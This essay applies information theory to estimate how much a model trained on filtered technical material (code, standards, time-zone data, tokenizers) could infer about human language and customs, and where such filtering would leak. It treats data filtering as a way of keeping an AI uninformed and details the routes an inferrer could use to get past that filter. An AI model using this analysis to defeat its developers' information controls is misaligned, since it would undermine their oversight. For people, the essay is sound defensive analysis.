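No accepted total exists for customs and institutions, but Landauer's figure gives a rough ceiling for the customs that everybody in a society follows. Each member has to remember all of these customs along with everything else they know, so together the customs can't take much more than 10⁹ bits, apart from any learned as skills, the way people learn to ride a bicycle. Written rules can exceed this limit because nobody has to remember them all. US federal regulations run to roughly 100 million words. A good predictor of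 English text needs about 6 bits a word, so these regulations take about 600 million bits, and they are only one part of one country's law.

Databases that describe many societies with the same list of questions give a much lower figure. Grambank covers the grammar of more than 2,400 languages with 195 questions, nearly all of them yes-or-no. One language's answers therefore take about 200 bits at most, and the answers for all the languages fit into about 60 kilobytes. D-PLACE does the same for customs. Its largest dataset covers about 1,300 societies and some 90 features, such as marriage rules and inheritance. Assuming each feature has six possible values on average, one society's profile takes at most 90 × log₂ 6, or about 233 bits.

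These are upper limits because they treat the features as unrelated. In general, the bits for a whole profile are

$$H(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i \mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i)$$

so a feature that the inferrer can predict from earlier ones adds little. The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) contains a good example. English puts verbs before objects ("eat rice") and has prepositions ("in Japan"), while Japanese does the reverse in both cases. The two verb orders are about equally common, so finding out which one a language has is worth 1 bit. But among languages in WALS with a clear preference on both points, about 94% follow either the English or the Japanese combination. Once the inferrer knows the verb order, the other feature is worth only 0.33 bits, and the pair takes 1.33 bits instead of 2.

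Institutions are correlated too. Seshat is a database of past societies, and Peter Turchin and colleagues analysed 414 of them in 2018. A single dimension accounted for about three quarters of the variation in nine measures of social complexity, including population, levels of government and writing. That doesn't mean three quarters of the bits are redundant. Suppose that each measure takes 3 bits to record on its own, or 27 bits in all. If each has a variance of 1, the main dimension has 6.75 of the total variance of 9. Spreading the rest evenly leaves 0.28 for each of the other eight dimensions. If the measures follow bell curves, the correlations save

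$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log_2 6.75 + 8\log_2 0.28\right) \approx 6 \text{ bits}$$

and leave 21. The saving is modest because the number of bits depends on the logarithm of the variation, so even small departures from the main pattern take bits to record.

A database also contains only the answers to questions researchers thought to ask. Recording whether a society has written law takes at most 1 bit, but recording what the law requires can take millions. For unwritten customs, a better guide might be the length of an ethnography, a book describing how a people lives. At 6 bits a word, a 200,000-word ethnography takes 1.2 million bits. That seems a reasonable working figure for one society, but only for a reader who knows English and already understands ordinary human life.

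### Bits needed for each target

| Target | Bits needed | Starting point assumed | Reliability |
|---|---:|---|---|
| English, including its concepts | 12.5 million | All possible outcomes of learning equally likely | Order of magnitude at best |
| English, given the concepts | About 1 million | Human concepts | Rough estimate; depends on vocabulary size |
| Innate psychology, upper limit | 6 billion | Physics and a cell that can read DNA | Firm as a limit on what DNA can carry |
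| Innate psychology, likely limit | 300 million | The same | Guess about how much DNA affects the brain |
| Human–chimpanzee differences, all DNA | 300 million to 1.1 billion | A chimpanzee genome | Fair for the raw count |
| Human–chimpanzee differences in behaviour | 3–11 million | A full understanding of chimpanzees | Guess that 1% of the raw count matters |
| Connections in one adult brain | About 4 × 10¹⁵ | A numbered list of neurons | Order of magnitude; mostly not shared between people |
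| One adult's usable memory | 1 billion | A working human mind without memories | Order of magnitude; omits skills |
| One society's coded customs | At most 233 | The list of questions and possible answers | Assumes six values per feature; too high if features are correlated |
| One society's customs in prose | About 1 million | English and ordinary human life | Guess based on the length of a book |

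These figures can't simply be added up because they overlap. An adult's memory, for example, already includes a language and the customs of at least one society. The genome and one adult's memory can be added, and they total about 7 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. Using the lower guess for innate psychology instead of the whole genome, the total is 1.3 billion bits, most of it from memory.

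## Working out the least data that could settle a question

The number of bits needed to answer a question sets a minimum on the data that could settle it. If a question takes 500,000 bits and each file in a corpus carries one bit about it, no inferrer can settle it with 1,000 files, however intelligent. But an inferrer may tolerate some risk of error or need only part of the answer, so finding the minimum takes more than dividing the bits needed by the bits per file.

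### Fano's inequality

Suppose that the truth V is one of N equally likely possibilities and that the inferrer makes a guess V̂. If the guess carries I bits about the truth, the probability of error is at least

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 N}$$

In *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, Scarlett and Cevher (2019) describe Fano's inequality as the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving that no algorithm can do a task, and arguably still the most versatile.

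The proof asks how much uncertainty about the truth remains for someone who sees the guess. That person could first find out whether the guess is right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it is right, nothing remains to learn. If it is wrong, which happens with probability P_e, the truth is one of the other N − 1 possibilities, and finding it takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Therefore

$$H(V \mid \hat V) \le H_2(P_e) + P_e \log_2(N-1) \le 1 + P_e \log_2 N$$

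where H₂(P_e) is the entropy of the yes-or-no question "is the guess wrong?". The left side equals log₂ N − I, and rearranging gives the inequality. By the data-processing inequality, a guess can't carry more information about the truth than the corpus behind it does. I can therefore stand for the information in the corpus, and the limit then applies to every possible inferrer.

A set of n yes-or-no observations carries at most n bits of information. For example, picking one programmer out of a million with at most a 10% chance of error takes at least 17 such observations.

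### From bits to lines of code

Matching 40,000 English words to 40,000 known concepts takes 553,809 bits. For an inferrer to get the whole matching right with at most a 10% chance of error, the corpus must carry

$$I \ge 0.9 \times 553{,}809 - 1 \approx 498{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose each line of code carries 0.01 bit about the matching, an assumed rate. The inferrer would then need at least 50 million independent lines, somewhat more than the Linux kernel contains. Public code collections hold billions of lines, so this minimum would do little to prevent the inference. If each line carried a thousandth as much, the minimum would rise to 50 billion lines and would start to be an obstacle.

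The 10% allowance is probably too generous to the inferrer. Fano's inequality has to cover odd cases, such as a corpus that contains the complete answer nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, which carries 90% of the bits on average. But if the corpus consists of many small, independent clues, an inferrer with only 90% of the bits would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere. Scarlett and Cevher mention stronger methods that can remove the allowance, which would raise the minimum here to about 55 million lines.

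All these figures are minimums. An inferrer with 55 million lines might still fail because it searches badly or the clues don't combine well.

### Yes-or-no facts

Fano's inequality in the form above is useless for yes-or-no questions. With N = 2, its lower bound on the error probability is −I, which is never positive and so rules nothing out. Keeping the term H₂(P_e) gives the tighter bound I ≥ 1 − H₂(P_e), so an error rate of 1% requires at least 0.92 bits.

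To turn this into a number of files, compare the files that people would produce if the answer were yes with those they would produce if it were no. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of file x in the two cases. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

measures how strongly an average file favours "yes" when "yes" is true. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. For independent files the divergences add up, so n files provide n × KL.

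An inferrer that starts with even odds does best by choosing whichever answer makes the files likelier. If P and Q are the probabilities of the whole set of n files in the two cases, its error rate δ satisfies

$$\delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\sum \min(P,Q) \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(\sum \sqrt{PQ}\Big)^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{4}e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the third uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Solving for n gives

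$$n \ge \frac{\ln\left(1/(4\delta)\right)}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

With an error rate of 1% and a divergence of 0.001 nats per file, the inferrer needs at least ln(25)/0.001 ≈ 3,200 files.

A divergence of 0.001 nats is a very faint signal. It could come from a coding habit that appears in 50% of files if the answer is yes and in 52.2% if it is no. The best test based on that habit needs about 10,800 files to reach 1% error, so the bound is too low by a factor of about three. The same divergence could also come from a rare giveaway that appears in one file in 1,000 if the answer is no and never appears if it is yes. An inferrer can then reach 1% error with about 3,900 files.

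*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) gives a more exact rule. With even odds, the number of files needed is, up to a constant factor, ln(1/δ) divided by the square of the *Hellinger distance*, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Unlike the divergence, this distance is the same in both directions and is always finite, even when there is a giveaway.

If the divergence is zero, the files look the same whichever answer is true, and no number of them can settle the question. Filters will rarely reduce the divergence to exactly zero, but getting close still greatly increases the number of files needed. At a billionth of a nat per file, the minimum is 3.2 billion files.

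That minimum is for one question, but it doesn't multiply with the number of questions. The same 3,200 files could settle hundreds of yes-or-no questions if a different habit revealed each answer.

### When roughly right is enough

Recovering the whole matching means getting all 40,000 words exactly right, and one mix-up between "crocus" and "freesia" counts as failure. Hardly any use of English requires that. *Rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon founded, deals with the more realistic case. Someone first chooses a score d for how bad each mistake is and an average score D that they can accept. The number of bits needed is then

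$$R(D) = \min\; I(V;\hat V) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[d(V,\hat V)] \le D$$

where the minimum covers every way of producing guesses that are good enough.

A version of Fano's inequality covers guesses that only need to be close enough. It replaces N with N/N_max, where N_max is the largest number of possible truths for which a single guess would be close enough. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (Duchi and Wainwright, 2013) extends this version to continuous quantities. The following table gives log₂(N/N_max) for words under each standard of success, without any allowance for failure, and converts it to lines at the assumed 0.01 bit per line.

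| Standard of success | Bits needed | Lines of code |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 40,000 words exactly right | 553,809 | 55 million |
| 90% of the words exactly right | 493,000 | 49 million |
| Every word in the right group of 100 similar concepts | 344,000 | 34 million |
| The 1,000 most common words exactly right, given their concepts | 8,500 | 850,000 |
| The same 1,000 words, each in the right group of 100 | 3,300 | 330,000 |

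Allowing 10% of the words to be wrong reduces the number of bits needed by only 11%. Scarlett and Cevher found the same pattern in group testing, where a laboratory looks for a few infected people by testing mixed samples. Allowing the laboratory to miss a tenth of the infected people reduces the minimum number of tests by about a tenth.

The large reduction in the data needed comes from concentrating on the most common words. The thousand most common words make up roughly three quarters of ordinary text, so knowing only those words is enough for a high score if the score weights words by how often people use them. A developer who relied on the 50-million-line figure would overestimate the protection by a factor of about 60. This factor is uncertain because code may carry more information about some common words ("time", "name") than about others ("love", "mother").

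### Matching two networks

Even a partial answer can require a lot of data. Suppose the inferrer knows which words tend to occur together in a corpus and which concepts tend to go together in the world. It can then treat these as two networks and try to match words to concepts so that the links agree. Mathematicians study this problem with pairs of random networks, in which each link in one is correlated with its counterpart in the other.

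*Settling the Sharp Reconstruction Thresholds of Random Graph Matching* (2021) covers links whose strengths follow bell curves. If n is the number of items and ρ is the correlation between corresponding links, it becomes possible to match every item correctly once nρ² exceeds about 4 ln n. Below that threshold, it is impossible to match even a fixed fraction of them correctly. For 40,000 words, the threshold is a correlation of only 0.033. Each link then carries less than a thousandth of a bit, but there are 800 million links. If links are yes-or-no and sparse, the change is less abrupt, and matching almost all items requires weaker evidence than matching every one.

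*Shared information governs multi-view planted matching* (2026) covers items that have descriptions of their own, such as a record of how programmers use each word. When the correlations are weak, the two descriptions of an item must share about log₂ n bits for the inferrer to match almost all of n items, and 2 log₂ n to match every one. For 40,000 words, that is 15.3 and 30.6 bits per word. Exact matching takes twice as much because the inferrer must rule out a swap between any of the 800 million pairs of words.

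More sources make the task easier. Code, circuit diagrams and safety standards, for example, might each give a faint picture of the same network. *Statistical-computational gap in multiple Gaussian graph alignment* (2025) finds that the correlation needed for partial recovery is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of networks, as long as that number isn't too large. With a hundred networks instead of one, a tenth of the correlation would be enough.

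Small fragments are harder to place. *Information-Theoretic Limits on Exact Subgraph Alignment Problem* (2026) proves that no method can locate a piece of a network if the links inside the piece carry fewer bits than it takes to specify its position. Matching m words to some of 40,000 concepts takes about 15.3m bits, while the m(m − 1)/2 possible links between the words carry at most 1 bit each. The match therefore needs at least 32 words, even if the two networks agree perfectly. If only one in a thousand possible links exists, each possible link carries 0.011 bits on average, and the minimum rises to about 2,700 words.

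Some words may have no counterpart among the inferrer's concepts. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for the Alignments of Partially Correlated Graphs* (2024) extends the theory to networks that only partly overlap, where the inferrer must also work out which items have counterparts.

### Decoding a language without a dictionary

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which an inferrer could learn a language from text alone, with no translations to compare. It was written with sperm whales in mind, so it doesn't assume that the unknown language shares grammar or subject matter with one the inferrer already knows.

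The other assumptions are that the inferrer has a prior probability for each possible translation, that this probability is above zero for every correct translation, and that the correct translator belongs to a known family of candidates and never gives two different texts the same translation. The inferrer applies every candidate to the texts it has collected and keeps the one whose translations are most probable overall.

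One of their models represents language as a network of facts. In their example, a few Welsh sentences describe which animals eat which. The word "siarc" appears twice in one of them, and the only English sentence that repeats an animal is "sharks eat sharks", so "siarc" probably means "shark". The other words follow from their links to it. The error is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m}}$$

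*n* is the number of concepts, *r* the number of words in the unknown language, *d* the average number of links per concept, and *m* the number of sentences. α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the two networks agree. More sentences shrink the second term but not the first, because some words may fit the network equally well in several places. Only more links or better agreement can settle where those words belong. A language with more links per concept is therefore easier to decode, and if α halves, the language needs four times as many links per concept to keep the first term the same.

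The full theorem's constants are too large for it to be useful in predicting actual error rates. With 40,000 words on each side and α = 0.5, it can't guarantee an error below 46%, even with unlimited text and the most favourable density of links. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the trend in simulations with only ten concepts, where a computer could try every translator, and found that errors fell as agreement and the number of words increased.

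Their other model assumes no grammar at all. Instead, the laws of nature rule out some texts in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will sooner or later turn a sensible text into nonsense, and the inferrer can then discard it. If α is now the fraction of texts that are nonsense (at most a half), the error is at most

$$\frac{6}{\alpha}\max\left(\frac{1}{m}, \frac{16}{|T|}\right)\ln\frac{6|\Theta|}{\delta}$$

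where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators, |T| the number of texts that the language could contain before the nonsense is removed, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. For the 40,000! ways of matching words to concepts, with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, about 46 million texts are enough to translate 90% of texts correctly, provided that the language has at least 740 million possible texts. The corresponding formula for learning from translated examples gives 3.8 million pairs. In theory, then, doing without a dictionary costs only a factor of 12 here. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some families of translators, no method can beat their bound by more than a constant factor.

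This result is a reason to worry about leaving English comments in a technical corpus. An inferrer can use physics and engineering to recognize many statements as nonsense, and that could be enough to begin decoding the comments. But the theory applies only if the inferrer has texts to decode, and a filter that removes every comment and every meaningful name leaves no sentences to start from. The theory also leaves out computing time, and nobody can try 40,000! translators one by one.

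Practical results are weaker than the theory. Goldwasser and colleagues cite evaluations in which translation systems trained without parallel texts, even on several orders of magnitude more data, did worse than ordinary ones. A later paper, *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), applies this kind of translation to languages that artificial agents develop among themselves.

Symmetry can also make a question impossible to settle, even with unlimited data. If a quantity follows a bell curve, replacing every value with its mirror image leaves the curve unchanged, so the data can't show whether a translator has flipped everything, and the divergence between the two answers is in effect zero. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, describe how such symmetries can lead an image translator to turn a handwritten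 2 into a printed 9. They proved that a single correctly paired example removes the ambiguity if, roughly speaking, each input feature affects only a few output features. In practice, up to ten pairs were usually enough for images of 128 × 128 pixels. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) instead uses labels that let the system match several subgroups separately.

Both results concern continuous data such as images and may not carry over to words. But they suggest that a filter could fail by missing a single labelled example.

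### Common mistakes with these bounds

The figure of 50 million lines came from adding up the bits in separate lines. As Scarlett and Cevher point out, this is safe only if the lines are independent of each other given the true answer. Otherwise, two lines together can carry more information than the sum of what each carries alone. For example, one file might record that most users of a drinks machine choose option 3, and another that option 3 is tea. Someone would need both files to learn whether people prefer tea, so a developer who checked each file separately would find nothing to remove.

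Copying has the opposite effect. Programmers reuse each other's code, and if every line in a corpus of 50 million appears ten times, there are only 5 million different lines. At 0.01 bit each, they carry at most 50,000 bits, a tenth of the simple sum.

Another mistake is to assume equal odds when some answers are likelier than others. An inferrer that is already 99% sure of a yes-or-no fact can reach an error rate of 1% without reading a single file. The word-matching estimate has the same weakness. Common words tend to be short, so an inferrer that knows how often people mention each concept can rule out many matchings in advance. If H(V) is the entropy that remains, Fano's inequality becomes

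$$I \ge H(V) - 1 - P_e \log_2 N$$

If such clues reduced the entropy from 553,809 bits to 300,000, the minimum for a 10% chance of error would fall from 498,000 bits to about 245,000. If they reduced it to 50,000, the right side of the formula would be negative, so it would set no minimum. Scarlett and Cevher describe variants that work better when some answers are much more likely than others.

People also mistake averages for upper limits. Suppose a corpus carries 10 bits about 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts. That averages 0.01 bit per fact, but the corpus may reveal ten of the facts completely and nothing about the rest. Mutual information is itself an average over the files that people might have written. A file with a 1% chance of containing a complete dictionary carries about 5,500 bits about the word matching on average, but all 553,809 if the dictionary is there.

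Worst-case theorems can mislead in a similar way. To prove that a task is hard, mathematicians often pick cases that are especially difficult to tell apart and show that every method must fail on at least one. A method may still do well on all the easier cases. A developer who wants to keep particular facts from an AI therefore needs a bound for each fact, calculated from the files the AI will receive.

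## Finding what technical material says about people in general

Engineers put facts about people into technical files for ordinary reasons. They make things for people to look at, listen to and hold, they have to follow local customs, and they choose names that their colleagues will understand. An auditor can put an upper bound on what each item carries by counting the bits needed to store it:

| Item in the files | What it concerns | How to count it | Upper bound in bits |
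|---|---|---|---:|
| JPEG's example table for brightness | The faintest patterns people can see | 64 numbers of 8 bits | 512 |
| MPEG audio's table of hearing thresholds | The quietest tone people can hear at each pitch | About 100 numbers of 13 bits | 1,300 |
| The 1931 colour-matching table | How people match colours | 243 numbers of 14 bits | 3,400 |
| Summary of an army body survey | Sizes of adult bodies | 372 numbers of 10 bits | 3,700 |
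| First day of the week in each country | Custom | About 250 choices of 2 bits | 500 |
| Time-zone rules without comments | Governments' decisions about clocks | Just over 100 kilobytes | 900,000 |
| Names for 1,000 of 40,000 known concepts | Vocabulary | 1,000 words at 15.3 bits | 15,300 |

Most of these items contain far fewer bits of information about humanity than the upper limit in the table, because neighbouring numbers can usually be predicted from each other and some digits reflect rounding or chance details of an experiment.

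### Eyes, ears and bodies

A program that saves a picture as a JPEG cuts it into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a uniform tone to fine checks. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result, so a larger divisor saves space but loses accuracy. The JPEG standard, published by the International Telecommunication Union, includes two example tables "based on psychovisual thresholding", meaning they come from tests of what people can see. The divisors for brightness run from 10 for a coarse pattern to 121 for a fine one, because people have trouble seeing faint detail when it is very fine.

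The table for colour also has 64 entries, but the number 99 fills 51 of them and the other 13 use only eight different numbers. Nine numbers and a short rule for placing them are therefore enough to reproduce the table, and they take a little over 72 bits instead of 512.

Programmers copy these tables widely. FFmpeg's *jpegquanttables.c*, a source file from a popular video program, contains both, with a comment that, according to the standard, they give "good" quality, or "very good" if the values are halved. Watson explains in *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images* that the user supplies the table for each JPEG picture, and that it is included with the compressed image. A corpus with a million pictures may therefore hold a million copies of the same facts about eyesight, though the inferrer would still have to work out that the pictures are meant to be looked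 at.

Hearing shows how loose the upper bounds can be. The MPEG standard behind MP3 lists the quietest tone people can hear at about a hundred frequencies, so that an encoder can leave out sounds nobody would notice. But these thresholds follow a smooth curve, and a formula by the acoustician Ernst Terhardt comes close to it with six constants:

$$T(f) = 3.64\,f^{-0.8} - 6.5\,e^{-0.6(f-3.3)^2} + 0.001\,f^4$$

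Here *f* is the frequency in kilohertz and *T* is the threshold in decibels. At 10 bits per constant, the curve takes 60 bits instead of 1,300.

The formula also contains a clue about anatomy. People hear best at around 3,300 hertz, partly because the ear canal resonates there. A tube with one closed end resonates when the wavelength is four times its length. Since sound travels at 343 metres per second, a resonance at 3,300 hertz implies a tube 2.6 centimetres long, which is about the length of the ear canal. An inferrer that suspected the ear contained such a tube could calculate its length from physics alone.

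In 1931, the International Commission on Illumination published a table of how much of three standard primaries an average person needs to match light of each wavelength. The sRGB standard, which most screens follow, needs only part of this information. It calculates brightness by giving red, green and blue the weights 0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722. The weights add up to one, so any two determine the third, and specifying two takes about 27 bits. They depend on the exact colours that screens produce as well as on human vision. Almost any colour image reveals that people have three kinds of colour receptor, which is just 2 bits of information to an inferrer that considers any number from one to four equally likely.

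Designers of vehicles and equipment use surveys of body measurements. In one survey, the US Army measured 93 dimensions of about 6,000 soldiers. The averages and standard deviations for men and women make up the 372 numbers in the table above. The full records would take over 5 million bits, but nearly all of that describes particular soldiers and adds little about people in general.

An inferrer could still estimate body sizes if the surveys were deleted from the corpus. US building codes generally require steps in public buildings to be between 4 and 7 inches (10 to 18 centimetres) high. An inferrer that considered any step height up to a metre equally likely would gain about 3.7 bits of information about step height from this rule, and it could gain at least as much from a single drawing of a staircase. The dimensions of door handles, chairs and keyboards provide similar clues. A filter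 can't remove these dimensions without making the drawings useless.

### Clocks and customs

Computers work out local time from a database distributed by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). The database is largely a record of political decisions. Samoa had no 30 December in 2011, for example, because its government moved the country to the other side of the international date line.

In 2018 Morocco adopted summer time for the whole year except Ramadan. Ramadan follows the moon, so it starts about 11 days earlier each year, and Morocco's clock changes move with it. An inferrer that knew astronomy could notice this and conclude that one lunar month a year matters to Moroccans, though it couldn't learn why from the clock changes alone. It might find the reason in the maintainers' comments in the database, which quote laws and newspaper reports.

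The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for text characters, publishes a collection of *locale data* that programs use to show dates, prices and measurements the way users in a given country expect. The first day of the week takes at most 2 bits per country, but the collection also contains names for months, currencies, units and emoji in a large number of languages. It includes conversion factors for the units, so an inferrer that knows the length of a metre can learn what "foot" means as a measurement. The entries correspond across languages, so the collection is also a small multilingual dictionary. A developer might easily let it through the filter as harmless configuration data.

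### Why names matter most

Renaming a program's functions and variables doesn't change how it runs. Programmers choose these names, or *identifiers*, to help other people. *NatGen* (2022) therefore distinguishes the formal channel in source code, which compilers use, from the natural channel of names and comments. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) similarly describes a program as having two readers, a human and a machine.

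An inferrer can use the formal content of a corpus to decode its natural language. If the corpus contains a function called "sort", the inferrer can run it on the list 3, 1, 2 and get 1, 2, 3. After a few more lists, it will know what the function does, and so at least part of what the word "sort" means. Learning this pairing provides up to 15.3 bits of information, as does seeing someone point at a dog and say "dog". Someone with only prose in an unknown language would have to infer meanings from how the words occur together.

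Identifiers also take up most of the text. Deissenboeck and Pizka (2006), in *Concise and consistent naming*, analysed 2.7 million lines of Eclipse, a programming tool written in Java. Identifiers made up 33% of the tokens (words, numbers and symbols) and 71.5% of the characters, excluding comments and spaces. Song, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Code Needs Comments*, found that comments made up 12 to 22% of the non-space characters in a large code collection, depending on the language, and 19% in Java. If Eclipse is typical, identifiers therefore make up about 58% of the non-space characters in Java source, comments 19% and everything else 23%.

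Song and colleagues counted about 52 billion characters in comments alone across the ten languages in the collection. At five letters a word, that is some 10 billion words, or a thousand times what an English-learning child hears in a year. Much of this text isn't ordinary English, though. In *Preprocessing Source Code Comments for Linguistic Models*, Matskevich and Gordon (2022) question the common assumption that comments are mostly proper sentences, and note that comments often contain structures not found in other text. Even if only a tenth were ordinary prose, there would still be a billion words of it.

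Good names are easier to decode than bad ones. Deissenboeck and Pizka's ideal is a one-to-one match between names and concepts, which is also what an inferrer has to find. Real code falls short of this ideal. For example, programmers use "file" for both a file and its name, and call the same thing "accountNumber" in one place and "number" in another. Names can also be wrong. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes a language model that kept plausible but false names when it reconstructed scrambled code. An inferrer that trusts names without running the code could learn the wrong meanings.

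Code defines some words much better than others. It can show exactly what "maximum" means, but reveals little about "love". Metaphors fall in between. In many operating systems, a running program that starts another is called the "parent" and the new one the "child". One program can "kill" another, and a child whose parent has ended is an "orphan". An inferrer could learn from this how several words for family and death relate to each other, without learning that they are about living things.

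Names also help current AI models work out what a program is for. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) replaced the names in programs with uninformative or misleading ones and tested how well four models summarised the programs. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper. Without them, it described the changes to a grid line by line. Its score for summarising whole classes (bundles of related functions and data) fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, while DeepSeek V3's fell only from 87.7 to 76.7. On solutions to programming contests, where names are often single letters, GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 73.4 to 70.1. GPT-4o also did the grading, so these scores are only a rough guide.

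The scores after renaming probably overstate what could be inferred from the remaining code alone. The four models had been trained on web text about games, banks and shops, so they could match a familiar structure to its usual purpose. A model trained only on the filtered files would lack that background. But newer models may infer more from the structure than these four did.

In principle, deleting comments and renaming identifiers removes about 77% of the characters in Java source. What remains includes Java's keywords, such as "if", "while" and "return". There are about 50 of them, so they reveal at most 765 bits about English vocabulary. In practice, a filter has to leave more of the original text, because renaming a function from an outside library breaks the program unless the library changes too. Error messages and menu items also remain unless the filter removes them separately,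 and the numbers in the JPEG tables remain either way.

### What raw measurements reveal

A million readings from a temperature sensor in an empty field contain almost no information about people beyond the choices they made when they set it up. Suppose they chose one of 100 units, a minimum and maximum temperature at 10 bits each, a time between readings at 10 bits, and one of eight levels of precision. Those choices total about 40 bits, regardless of the number of readings.

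These choices can still be revealing. A thermometer that covers only 35 to 42 °C is probably for measuring something that stays within that range. If an inferrer had considered all temperatures from 0 to 100 °C equally likely, guessing that this is the human body gives it 3.8 bits about body temperature. Astronomers measure the brightness of stars on a scale where the faintest visible to the naked eye are about magnitude 6. A filter could convert these magnitudes to physical units, but it couldn't hide a range or the decision to measure something.

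A simplified radiotherapy program in Monperrus's paper mixes physics with human decisions. It includes the rate at which water weakens a beam of radiation, 0.0494 per centimetre at a particular energy, and this rate is the same everywhere in the universe. But the program uses water because it stands in for human tissue, and it checks the dose at a depth of 10 centimetres. From these two choices, a reader could guess that somebody wants to irradiate objects that contain a lot of water and are at least 10 centimetres thick.

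### Why corpus size misleads

A very large corpus can still repeat the same few facts. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) measured the complete histories of 306 public software projects. A typical project's history contained the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code, and mature projects had 89, because each edit leaves most of a file unchanged. In a typical project, only 8.7% of the bytes in the files an edit touched were new.

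Projects also copy from each other. Chopra cites a finding by Lopes and colleagues that 70% of the files on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, were clones. Copying raises the earlier minimum of 55 million independent lines for matching English words to their concepts. With 19 copies of each line in the history, the minimum becomes about 1 billion lines, and if 70% of the files are also clones, it rises to 3.5 billion. Public code collections still contain enough lines.

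Smaller collections vary a lot. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, looked for near-duplicates in ten datasets whose creators had already tried to remove exact copies. He defined the duplication factor as

$$d = \frac{|D| - |X|}{|D|}$$

where |D| is the number of files and |X| the number left after counting each group of duplicates once. It ranged from 4.7% to 68.7%. Duplicates also distort tests of what a model has learned, since the same file can end up in both the training data and the test. In his experiments, this inflated some reported scores by up to 100%. A model that seems to have inferred a fact about people from code may simply have memorised a file that stated it.

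Removing duplicates helps less than the reported figures suggest. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes a clean-up that reduced a collection by 44%, to 3.98 billion files. Part of the reduction came from removing about 472 million data records that an earlier check had flagged. The procedure also keeps half of the files in each group of near-duplicates, so many copies remain.

However, programmers keep writing new code. Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019), in *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, found that the number of never-before-seen source files had grown exponentially for more than 40 years. Their archive held 4 billion unique files at the time, and Chopra puts it at 30.2 billion. But "unique" only rules out exact copies, and an entirely new file can still repeat known facts about people.

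If a fact appears in each of *n* independent files with probability *p*, the chance that the corpus contains it at all is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A fact that appears in one file in 1,000 has a 63% chance of turning up at least once in 1,000 files and a 99.3% chance in 5,000. After that, more files add almost nothing about this fact, though they can still turn up rarer ones. The amount of information, in bits, therefore grows quickly at first and then ever more slowly, while the size in gigabytes grows steadily.

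Repetition also makes facts harder to remove. Chopra found that a typical bug fix from a well-known test of AI coding ability was still present in 18 later versions of the files it changed. Standard software for removing duplicates may keep one of these versions, and for about half of all files the version it keeps is out of date. A revealing comment that a developer deleted from the latest version of a file could therefore still be in the training data, so the filter has to check every version.

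### Bits that enter outside the corpus

A model can also learn about people from its own design. Before training, developers usually build a *tokenizer*, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads. A common method starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of pieces into a new one. With 50,000 such steps, each choosing two from at most about 50,000 existing pieces, the tokenizer can hold

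$$50{,}000 \times 2\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 1.6 \text{ million bits}$$

If developers build the tokenizer from web text, many of its pieces will be common English words, listed roughly in order of frequency. GPT-2's tokenizer has a piece for "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated the forms of all English words at 400,000 bits, so an ordinary tokenizer could reveal a good part of the vocabulary before training starts, though not what the words mean. Developers can avoid this by building the tokenizer from the filtered corpus or by training the model directly on bytes.

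The architecture matters much less. If engineers try 1,000 designs and keep the one that works best on human language, their choice conveys at most log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. The same limit applies to choosing the best of several training runs.

Tasks and test questions can convey more. Picking one task out of a million takes 20 bits, so a list of 1,000 tasks could reveal up to 20,000 bits about what people want done. A thousand test questions of 100 words each, at 6 bits a word, contain about 600,000 bits. If developers train the model on its answers to these questions, some of that information can end up in the model.

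Even removing duplicates can add information. *UltraData-Code* gives priority to files from projects with more stars, which are approval votes from GitHub users. Choosing one of two near-identical files this way conveys up to 1 bit about which project people preferred. The actual amount is probably small, but the choice depends on human opinions that appear in neither file.

### Whether everything reveals everything

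Some privacy scholars worry that companies can use AI to infer almost any personal fact from almost any data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, call this idea "everything from everything". They respond to Daniel Solove, among others, citing his view that even electricity use or mouse clicks can reveal sensitive facts such as someone's religion or mental health. They also quote a more sweeping version from Paul Ohm and Scott Peppet, that "every fact about an individual reveals every other fact about that individual". If this were true, laws that give special protection to sensitive categories of data would make little sense. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call giving up on such categories *privacy nihilism*.

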